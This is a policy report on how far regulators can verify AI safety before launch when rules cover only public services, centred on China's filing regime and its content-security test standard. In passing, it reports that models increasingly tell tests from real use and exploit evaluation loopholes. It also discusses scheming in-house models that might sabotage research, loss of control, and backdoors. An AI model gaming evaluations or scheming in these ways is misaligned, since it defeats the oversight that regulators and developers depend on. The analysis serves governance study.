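# Whether regulators can verify pre-deployment safety when licensing covers only public-facing generative AI services

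## What a regulator can see before an AI service is launched

Generative AI services, such as chatbots, produce text, images or code on request. Some governments want to check these services before the public can use them. The strictest method is licensing, which prohibits an activity until an authority approves it. China uses a filing procedure that is formally a record but in practice often an approval, and it exempts those who only develop models or use them inside their own organisation. Under such a system, the regulator first deals with a company when it is about to launch a service. By then, the company has already done much of the work that affects safety, including collecting data, training and testing the model, securing it against theft and using it in-house.

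A company may train a model, let its own engineers use it for six months, and then launch a chatbot that runs on it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's own account that its staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The company is a developer while it trains the model and becomes a provider when it offers the chatbot to others. A rule for public-facing services binds it only from then on. The question is how much the regulator can find out about the months before launch and how much it must take on trust.

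### Who holds the evidence at each stage

Developers begin work on a model by gathering data from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. Outsiders can see the dataset and filters only if the developer publishes them. Even a full list of sources would be a limited guide to how the model behaves. Meta trained a language model called Galactica on curated scientific text, and it still produced false information much as models trained on unfiltered web pages do. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) use this example in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay on American proposals, to argue that evaluation results are more informative than descriptions of training data.

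The first round of training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer keeps the code and the logs. If it rents the chips, their owner also has some record of the job, so the amount of computing is one of the few things about training that someone other than the developer can measure. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26.

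The developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards, alternating between refining and testing until the results meet its specifications. Only the developer holds the records of this testing, including the tests the model failed. These records have also become weaker evidence, even for the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

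Outsiders learn the least about an AI model when it is used only in-house, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers trying out prompts. The public knows only what companies choose to say. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A regulator cannot learn from that statement what the model was allowed to access.

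Once a service is released, anyone can run a black-box test, which sends inputs to the service and looks only at the outputs. Users, journalists and competitors do much the same informally. Only the developer has white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and internal computations, unless it gives an evaluator access or publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A black-box test also covers only the finished product. A chatbot usually combines a model with other components, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers. If the engineers worked for six months with an unfiltered version, testing the finished chatbot reveals little about the version they used.

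After the launch, the developer keeps adjusting the model and connecting it to new tools. An outsider can repeat the black-box test but may not know that anything has changed. Guha and colleagues point out that further training, a new way of prompting or added software can push a model past a capability threshold it had not reached when the regulator examined it.

### Disclosure and verification

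Disclosure is information that a company gives a regulator about itself. Verification means checking a company's claim against evidence that the company does not control. If the company in the example states that its chatbot refuses to help with weapons, the regulator can test the chatbot. But a test at launch cannot confirm a claim that the company tested for this in the spring, before its engineers began to use the model. For that, the regulator would need dated records, which the company itself wrote.

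Disclosure without checks has a poor record in other fields. Guha and colleagues recount that, as the US Food and Drug Administration cut back its random sampling of food labels, government auditors concluded that the accuracy of some 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Charnock and colleagues argue that unverified statements are still useful because they create a record against which others can later assess what a company claims and does. That record helps most when something leaks or goes wrong, and less when the regulator has to decide whether to allow a launch.

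*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as third-party verification of the company's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. This requires more than testing the product, but most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers give assessors more access, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

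### Why lawmakers choose the launch

Launch is still an attractive point at which to check a service. A company cannot offer a service to the public in secret, so the regulator does not have to search for it. Launch is also when misuse and bad answers can begin to harm the public. Licensing only public services lets researchers experiment without asking permission and keeps the regulator's caseload manageable. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2023 and feared that requiring even a small share of them to be registered would overwhelm an agency.

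In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace the choice to the regulation of ordinary products, which assumes that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin at market entry. They concede that poorly defined boundaries could burden legitimate research, but point to industries where government oversight starts earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

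Some proposals for AI would also have regulators look earlier. Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal to license the development of the most advanced models, on the grounds that a model may be stolen or leaked, or may never be meant for wide release. They themselves think the familiar regulatory instruments would have problems at whatever stage a government applied them.

Disclosure rules can require information that nobody can produce, such as a forecast of a model's effects or a reliable explanation of how it reaches its answers. They also depend on the agency knowing what to ask for.

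A government registry of AI developers or models needs a rule for who must register. Researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and model size and training compute are rough proxies for capability because better methods let small models match older, larger ones. Someone must also check the registry's entries. In one sample of registered American clinical trials, almost 55 per cent violated federal reporting rules despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone.

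The difficult part of licensing is setting the safety standard. Crash tests imitate the accidents that cars have, but a general-purpose model has no fixed task, so the agency does not know which failures to test for. It must also decide when an update is large enough that the developer has to apply again.

Auditing needs standards too, and auditors who do not depend on the company. New York City twice postponed enforcement of its law on bias audits for hiring software because so many people asked what the audits had to contain. HireVue, which sells such software, advertised that it had passed an audit, but it had apparently limited the audit's scope severely. Randomised trials in environmental inspection suggest that paying auditors from government funds could help. Auditors paid this way reported more truthfully than those paid by the firm they inspected.

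Not all of these problems exist in every country. The concerns about staff and expertise apply to American agencies in 2023, and a regulator with its own testers may do better. The lack of a defined task and the constant updates come with the technology, so Chinese and European regulators face them too.

### Three gaps and a circle

Kwon and Casper examined the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, state laws in California and New York, and a bill in the US Congress, as they stood in January 2026. All of them leave in-house AI use only partly visible to regulators.

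Scope is often unclear. A law may exempt research without saying where research ends, or define deployment so that a model which never leaves the company does not count. Yet a model that writes code for its own successor is doing research and operational work at once. (China's exemption is a different matter, since there the rules leave in-house use out openly.)

Assessments happen at fixed points, while in-house systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with new training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be considerably more capable, though no single change was large enough to report. Under several of these laws, the company itself judges which changes are large enough to report. A company may also start by experimenting with a model and come to rely on it daily, without any clear moment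 of deployment.

The last gap is that a regulator can learn about a public service without the company's cooperation, but with an in-house system it learns only what the company chooses to disclose.

Kwon and Casper conclude from this that regulators of in-house systems face a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels information, judges compliance and enforces. For in-house systems, jurisdiction depends on the training compute, the capabilities, the uses and whether the model counts as deployed. The regulator needs those facts to show that it has jurisdiction, but it has no power to compel them until it does. A power to demand code, data and weights does not help an official who does not know whom to ask, or about which model.

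How easily a regulator can learn about unreleased systems depends on the company. Officials need no special powers to know that OpenAI and Anthropic exist and train large models, but they lack a list of the systems these companies run in-house. A legislature can help by requiring developers to come forward unasked. Kwon and Casper credit New York's registration duty with doing this, but a register of companies does not show which systems each one operates or how capable they are. If a developer keeps quiet, regulators may not find out until a whistleblower comes forward or the developer releases a system.

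### Whether in-house use is riskier

The gaps matter because a model may do harm before its launch. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation company Apollo Research, give several reasons why in-house use may carry more risk than public use, but they acknowledge that much of this was guesswork in April 2025.

Companies may test in-house systems less because they don't have to prepare them for release. They may apply weaker safeguards because safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and in-house use lacks the reputational pressure that comes with customers. They may also give in-house systems wider permissions to run code, use the company's chips, and perhaps alter the training of the next model. An employee who can rewrite a model's standing instructions could use it for private ends. Stix and colleagues call their comparison of in-house and released systems speculative, and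 say there was no public evidence about the permissions in-house systems have.

Other parts are better supported. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. They also use AI to build AI. AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, and Kwon and Casper cite a later statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the figure at Anthropic was about 90 per cent. Stix and colleagues fear a loop in which each model helps to make a stronger one while human oversight declines. The worst version involves scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Experimenters had seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled settings, but sabotage of a company's research by such a model was hypothetical.

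One reason a company can accept weaker safeguards for in-house use is that the users are employees it knows. The danger of misuse by strangers is therefore probably greatest at launch, and a check at that point is well timed. But for theft of the model's weights, abuse by insiders or loss of control, the months before launch matter as much or more.

### Five questions for every regime

The rules and proposals in the following sections differ in vocabulary and ambition. Putting the same five questions to each makes them comparable.

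1. Who is covered? A law may name providers, developers or both. Many use a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a fixed value, and scrutinise those above it more closely. As of January 2025 the quantity was mostly training compute.

2. When does the duty start? It may start before training, during it, with in-house use or at the launch. Where it depends on training compute, later use does not set it off: *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no compute-threshold regime that attaches a duty to the computing spent on running a model.

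3. What reaches the regulator? It could be a form, a summary, the underlying test data or the model itself. For in-house use, Charnock and colleagues would ask which tasks the model performs, how long it works without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

4. Can the regulator check this against something the developer does not control? A test of its own would qualify, as would a cloud company's records or an inspector on the premises. A second document from the same developer would not.

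5. What happens if the model is never launched? Stix and colleagues expect such cases. The company Safe Superintelligence has announced a single product, a safe superintelligence, and will very likely keep every earlier model to itself. Under a rule that attaches only to public-facing services, it would owe the regulator nothing for any of them.

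## China's filing requirement and its exemption for developers and in-house users

China has applied a rule of this kind since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other authorities. They are administrative rules rather than a statute. The government has planned a comprehensive AI law since 2023, but China had not enacted one when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) appeared, so the Interim Measures still govern how chatbots are offered to the Chinese public.

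### What the Measures require, and of whom

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology but have not offered such a service to that public. Coverage does not depend on the model's size or capabilities. The full English text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

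Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide these services, including through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A developer therefore cannot avoid the rules by selling access to its model instead of running its own chatbot. The article also defines "technology" and "user", but not "the public".

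Under Article 7, providers must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective measures to improve the quality of the data. The article expressly covers pre-training, so a company that launches a service becomes answerable for work it did before it was a provider. The law firm Han Kun (2026) reads the article as requiring providers to keep a ledger of where the data came from.

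Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The quoted phrase comes from earlier Chinese internet rules and refers to services that can spread views or help people to organise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as a duty to register a model and pass an assessment before release. That is a fair description of the practice, but Article 17 does not itself require providers to pass the assessment.

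Article 19 gives inspectors their most useful power over the months before launch. *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, translates it as requiring providers to explain the "source, scale and type" of their training data. Providers must also explain how their algorithms work and what rules their staff followed in labelling data, cooperate with inspections, and give inspectors technical and data support. An explanation alone is still only disclosure, but an inspector could use these duties to ask for the records behind it. The duties apply only to providers.

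### How the exemption came about

The CAC published a stricter draft in April 2023. It already applied to those who research, develop or use generative AI products "to provide services to the public" in China, in a sentence that PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) quotes. Some later accounts overstate its scope by describing it as covering all research and development. But the draft named research and development as regulated activities and had no exemption, so a laboratory working on a future chatbot could not be sure when its duties began.

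The final text removed research and development from that sentence and added the exemption. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at Han Kun, reviewed the other changes within days in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*. Nearly all of those changes favoured the companies.

| | April 2023 draft | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products to serve the public | Use of generative AI to serve the public; other research, development and use exempt |
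| Training data | Providers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Every public generative AI service | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must correct the model, with no deadline |
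| Penalties where other laws are silent | Included fines and termination of the service | Warnings, public criticism, correction orders and suspension of the service |

Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the exemption. It greatly reduces a company's compliance burden while it develops a model, and it reassures the many businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently. The official questions and answers, in the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, repeat the exemption and the general aim of balancing development with security, but give no reason for exempting services that are not offered to the public.

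The political background helps to explain the exemption. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording, and large technology companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The law professor Angela Zhang adds in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which weakens its commitment to regulating them strictly.

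The exemption also fits the rules' purpose. Zhang identifies the fear of losing control over public discourse as the main motive for Chinese AI regulation. A model that nobody outside a company can use has little way to influence that discourse, so launch is the right time for a censor to check it.

### The filing procedure

No official document describes the whole procedure. The fullest public account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise read the Chinese documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, but they agreed that the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing.

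A company usually begins with algorithm filing, which English-language writers often call algorithm registration. The CAC introduced it in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a user. A provider had to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, so filing originally came after launch. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan found from the registry's user manual that the CAC also asked for a list of the datasets behind each algorithm and kept most of that list private to protect trade secrets. According to Bit Wise, algorithm filing is relatively easy and largely a formality.

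Public-facing generative services then go through a second, harder procedure, the large-model filing. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user service agreement, its data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so the CAC's provincial office can try the model before launch. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies, whose names they did not know. All the insiders expected the tests to focus on politically and legally sensitive content.

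If the officials do not like the answers, the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on selected examples) and submits it again, sometimes over several rounds. When the officials are satisfied, the provincial office publishes the filing, and the CAC later adds it to a national list. It was unclear in 2024 whether companies started the second procedure themselves or waited for the CAC to ask, and whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing.

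Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement, in which the algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to its provincial office. Applications that directly call a model already on the list now have a simpler process. Their operators register with the local office, which mainly records who runs the application, which filed model it calls and how it handles safety.

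Qian points out in a study of the registry in *China's AI Landscape* that a developer has to finish a model before submitting it. The test accounts therefore allow officials only to run black-box tests of the finished service, not to examine earlier versions.

### Whether filing amounts to a licence

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy describe the procedure in almost opposite ways. Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reports lawyers' observations that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Sheehan, in the Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding official acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

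The two disagree less than these passages suggest. Another version of Zhang's article describes the security assessment before launch as a "licensing requirement" and China as the first country to impose one on such services. She argues more broadly that Chinese AI law is lenient and signals to the industry that the state wants growth. These claims are compatible, because a country can require approval and still approve almost every applicant.

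Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on the main point: regulators get access to generative AI products before the public does, and they can keep a product offline. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The government does not publish refusals. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. This is not a pass rate, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

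These interviews are more than two years old, and the CAC has since promised to streamline the process. The best later evidence is *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese system with the British register of algorithms used in government. British departments publish their own entries, and no regulator reviews them before the algorithm goes into use. In China, failure to meet the requirements can prevent deployment, and Pi and colleagues classify the Chinese system as pre-market approval. They distinguish the full filing from the lighter registration, which is mainly for record-keeping and requires no prior approval on substance. They relied on official documents and registry entries rather than interviews, so their paper is better evidence of how the authorities designed the system than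 of how strictly officials apply it.

A company that offers its own model to the public needs something very like a licence, while one that builds an application on an already filed model needs something closer to registration. Even the full filing has a weak legal basis as a licence. Article 23 requires providers to obtain any permits required by other laws, but Duan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no law required one for generative AI services as such. The regulator's power to block a launch comes largely from its practice of not accepting the paperwork.

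### What the registry contains

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). New filings have risen every year. Singer and Sheehan give 64 for 2023 and 238 for 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025, which leaves 497 for the first ten months of 2026. Registrations are growing faster, from 435 at the end of 2025 to 955 ten months later. In September and October 2026, the authorities added 133 filings and 224 registrations.

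Singer and Sheehan take the faster approvals as a sign that the CAC has become confident it can control what chatbots write. Financial incentives may also play a part. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, as Pi and colleagues report, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for AI models from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The totals reflect how many services sought and obtained a place on the list, not how closely anyone examined them.

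Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, analysed more than 6,000 records from the registry, up to November 2025. One dataset lists generative AI services and shows who developed or deployed each model, where and when. The other comes from the filings for "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or altered media, and lists specific functions such as generating video or speech. Private companies dominate both development and deployment. Five provinces and cities account for more than 80 per cent of the models.

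The study's caveats matter more than its findings for a regulator interested in the period before launch. Listing typically takes two to five months from submission, so registry dates lag behind events. New deployments surged about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and newly developed models surged about six months after the release.

The records also list model families rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which differ considerably, appear as a single entry called "DeepSeek". The deep synthesis filings were meant to capture updates, but only a few developers refiled theirs, and only in 2022 and 2023. Readers of the registry therefore cannot tell which version officials tested, or whether it was the current one. Officials may know more, since Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch.

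The registry excludes in-house systems, non-public research (including military work) and services that Chinese companies offer only abroad. Qian infers from these omissions that AI products for businesses probably make up a larger share of the market than their share of the records. The registry may also omit some of China's most capable models, because it covers only those that companies chose to offer to the Chinese public.

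### Enforcement against unfiled services

In the summer of 2023, before the Measures took effect, the authorities ordered Apple to remove about a hundred unapproved ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store, according to Zhang.

Enforcement in 2025 was mostly local, and missing filings were only one possible ground for it. The law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter *China TMT* (2025) reports that regulators in Guangdong had non-compliant AI applications removed from app stores in the second quarter, but it does not specify the violations. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that authorities in Chongqing penalised an AI platform in December because it lacked the required security and moderation systems and its chat function had produced prohibited material. The case did not concern whether the operator had filed the service.

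Filing became a national priority in April 2026, when the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI applications. Failure to file or register was among the main targets of the first phase. Two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, 朱 and 吕 (2026), report in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") that the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in that phase. That total covers every kind of violation, so the number of unfiled services is unknown. The lawyers also describe a company that added a question-and-answer function to its product by calling a filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered the product. Local inspectors disagreed and made the company correct this.

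Inspectors can find such cases from outside because an operator must publicly display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either in the application or on its product page. An in-house system has no product page to check. The sanctions would not work well against it either, since the most severe one that the Measures add to existing law is suspension of the service.

### Three organisations

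Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a large model but does not publish it or sell access to it. Article 2 exempts the laboratory, and Articles 7 and 19 bind only providers, so the laboratory has no duties under the Measures concerning its training data and need not explain that data to an inspector. General laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply. If another company later builds a chatbot on the model, that company must show that the model has a lawful source and answer questions about training it did not carry out. If the laboratory opens its own API to the public, it becomes a provider and must file. Other Chinese rules address the separate questions raised by publishing the weights.

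A bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, where staff use it to summarise contracts. 朱 and 吕 read this as outside the Measures in principle, as long as only employees can use the system. The bank still has to protect the customer data that they enter. (For government bodies, a draft technical document of July 2025 would go further and have them choose filed models for their own work, according to Bird & Bird.)

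The exemption no longer applies when the bank puts the same assistant into its customer app. If the open-weight model has no filing, the bank would normally need to complete a full filing. If the bank instead called a filed model through an API, registration would usually be enough. Qian found seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks in the registry, but any tools their staff use internally are not listed.

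Fine-tuning makes the choice between the two routes harder. Writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to the bank's documents does not normally affect the model's status, but retraining it might. 朱 and 吕 find no public rule on how much retraining turns an application into a new model that needs its own filing. They would consider whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed substantially and whether the bank now controls the model independently.

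The third organisation runs a public chatbot, so it must meet all the duties, including those on training data, the security assessment, both filings, cooperation with inspectors and display of the filing number. Suppose its engineers have used a stronger successor in-house for six months. Duan and colleagues describe the exemption as covering research, development and use that do not serve the public, rather than companies that have no public service. On that reading, the successor stays outside the rules until launch, even though its owner is a provider. When the company launches it, Article 17 requires changes to the filing, but judging by Qian's data, the new version may never appear in the registry under its own name.

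The boundary of "the public" is least clear for business customers. Davis Wright Tremaine thought in 2023 that products for enterprises might be exempt. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read the scope broadly and may include some products intended only for businesses. Qian's records exclude services built for a single company but include those with many business clients, so the line may fall between the two. The definitions in the Measures also do not settle whether users invited to a limited trial count as the public, as when Baidu released Ernie Bot in March 2023 to invited users only.

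### The five questions

1. Who is covered? The Measures cover providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China. There is no threshold for training compute or capability, so a small company's chatbot may need a full filing while the most powerful unreleased model in the country needs none.

2. When does the duty start? In practice it starts shortly before launch, with the large-model filing. The duties on training data reach back to earlier work, but only once the developer becomes a provider.

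3. What reaches the regulator? It receives the company's self-assessment and supporting documents, along with an account for testing the model. It can also demand an explanation of the training data. None of the attachments that Bit Wise lists records how the company used the model in-house.

4. Can the regulator check this independently? It can check the answers of the finished service with its own questions, which is real verification. For training and earlier testing it has mainly the company's account. Article 19 would let inspectors go further with a provider, but the enforcement cases above concern missing filings and illegal content rather than training records.

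5. What happens if the model is never launched? The developer owes the CAC nothing under the Measures, however capable the model is and however many employees use it.

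## What China's pre-launch tests measure

The tests in a company's self-assessment follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. As a recommended standard it has no legal force of its own, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise thought the May 2024 draft might become binding in practice. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which have to take the tests, helped write the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

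### The 31 risks

Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. Providers must write test questions for each risk, and more questions for the first two groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
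| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medicine or finance | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, answers that do not help the user | 20 |

The list covers the content of a model's answers and hardly addresses its capabilities. It has no entry for helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. A question about making explosives could fit under national security, harm to health or "other content prohibited by laws", so a provider may include one but isn't required to. The standard does require providers to monitor for cyberattacks against the model.

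In February 2024, the committee behind the standard told developers in technical guidance, TC260-003, to pay attention to the long-term risks of models deceiving people, copying or modifying themselves, writing malware, or helping to make biological and chemical weapons. The guidance included no tests for these risks. As Bit Wise points out, the May 2024 draft of the standard dropped the passage, and the final text did not restore it.

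### Sample sizes and pass marks

Appendix B describes how to assess a service. These are its main numerical tests.

| Subject of the test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each medium (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% acceptable |
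| The model's answers | 1,000 questions graded by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each case |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The questions a model should refuse cover only the 17 political and discrimination risks. It should answer other questions on similar subjects, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that avoids every sensitive topic would fail.

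The answer test applies to the model's unfiltered output, so it reveals more about the model than a test of the finished chatbot would.

But the format is simple: one question, one answer. Bit Wise noted that the draft did not require red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer, and the final text does not require it either. (A separate Chinese standard on machine-learning security covers robustness to attack and may apply in part.)

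### What the assessor tests and what it reads

An assessor who follows Appendix B examines some things first-hand by questioning the model, reading samples of the training data, trying the complaints channel and checking that the computers used for training are separate from those that run the service. The assessor also interviews the person in charge of intellectual property and the staff who monitor the service.

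For most of what happened during development, the assessor reads the provider's records.

- **Data sources.** Providers must sample every source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The assessor takes at least a tenth of the records of these checks and verifies the percentages. It also looks for licences, contracts and users' consent. For data that the provider collected itself, it checks 1,000 items for details such as timestamps, and 100 more for material whose owners had forbidden collection.
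- **Training.** The assessor looks for records showing that the provider fine-tuned the model for safety and tested the result. It also reads the provider's security audits of its code.
- **Backdoors.** A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The assessor confirms that the provider has a method for detecting backdoors and has recorded using it, but does not search for any itself.
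- **Updates.** There should be a record of a new safety assessment after each important update. The standard does not define "important".

Appendix B does not specify who draws the samples. The standard applies to providers and serves as a reference for authorities and outside evaluators, so any of them could follow the same instructions. According to Bit Wise, the draft left all the tests to developers or agencies of their choice, and industry insiders said that almost no one hired an agency. Developers therefore usually sample the data, write the questions and grade the answers themselves.

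The standard suggests that providers build a bank of questions likely to produce risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test again. It does not require them to keep the questions used for training separate from those used for the reported results. A high score may therefore show only that the model has learned these particular questions, although providers must update the bank every month.

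As well as reviewing these scores, officials try the service themselves through the test accounts described earlier. Bit Wise cites a finding by NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, that provincial offices often expected more than the standard requires. NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of the minimum of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of 97 per cent.

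The training data are harder to check. A company could keep a clean dataset for inspection but train its model on a larger, dirtier one. Any assessor, including a government official, would then draw 4,000 items from the clean set and pass it. No step in Appendix B checks that the model was trained on the inspected dataset, for instance by comparing the dataset with a record fixed before training began. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing whom Bit Wise cites, argues that companies can use non-compliant data and conceal it. Several Chinese lawyers also told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data were difficult to enforce.

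Testing a service's answers is verification when officials choose the questions. Checking its training data is still close to disclosure, whoever does it, because the company decides which data the assessor sees.

### What 1,000 questions can reveal

A random sample of this size measures an average well. A model that gives acceptable answers 92 per cent of the time will pass the 90 per cent mark in about 99 of 100 attempts, while a model at 88 per cent will pass in about 3. The standard does not limit the number of attempts, and five independent attempts would raise the weaker model's chance of passing at least once to more than one in ten. The check of 4,000 training items is more precise. For a dataset near the pass mark, it estimates the acceptable share to within about 0.6 percentage points, even if the dataset contains billions of items.

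Rare failures are another matter. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without a single bad answer, and call its true failure rate p. The chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^1000.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

A service that gives no bad answers in a test of about 1,000 questions could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, usually approximated by dividing 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would produce about 3,000 bad answers daily.

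Now take a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 trials. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. The tester would need roughly 300,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The same service would produce it about ten times a day.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, that the test questions resemble what users will ask, that the graders recognise every bad answer, and that the company launches the model it tested. The assumption about the questions is the weakest, because providers write them to cover a list of risks and do not draw them from real conversations. Users who want a harmful answer also try different wordings until one works, and can then repeat and share it. A failure that would occur once in 100,000 random questions may happen almost every time for someone who knows the right prompt.

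The pass mark also applies to all the risks combined. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 20 would supply about 10 of the 1,000 questions in a sample. A model could fail all ten, lose one percentage point and pass comfortably. Even if it answered all ten correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for that risk would be about 26 per cent. If a future edition added biological weapons as a 32nd risk under these rules, a model that always helped with them could still pass.

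For controlling content, a mark of 90 per cent makes more sense than it may seem. One insulting or inaccurate answer usually does limited damage, and the total harm grows roughly with the number of such answers, so the average is worth measuring. The model is also only the first line of defence. Providers must screen users' input, handle complaints and employ people to monitor the service, and they can correct a fault once they find it. (Political content is more sensitive, which may explain the stricter 95 per cent mark for refusals.)

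If a model helps someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, a single case may be enough to cause serious harm, and correcting the model afterwards does not undo it. Testers who worry about such harm therefore have less use for an average. They try to bring out the worst behaviour they can, since one instance shows that the model is capable of it.

### Independent tests of Chinese models

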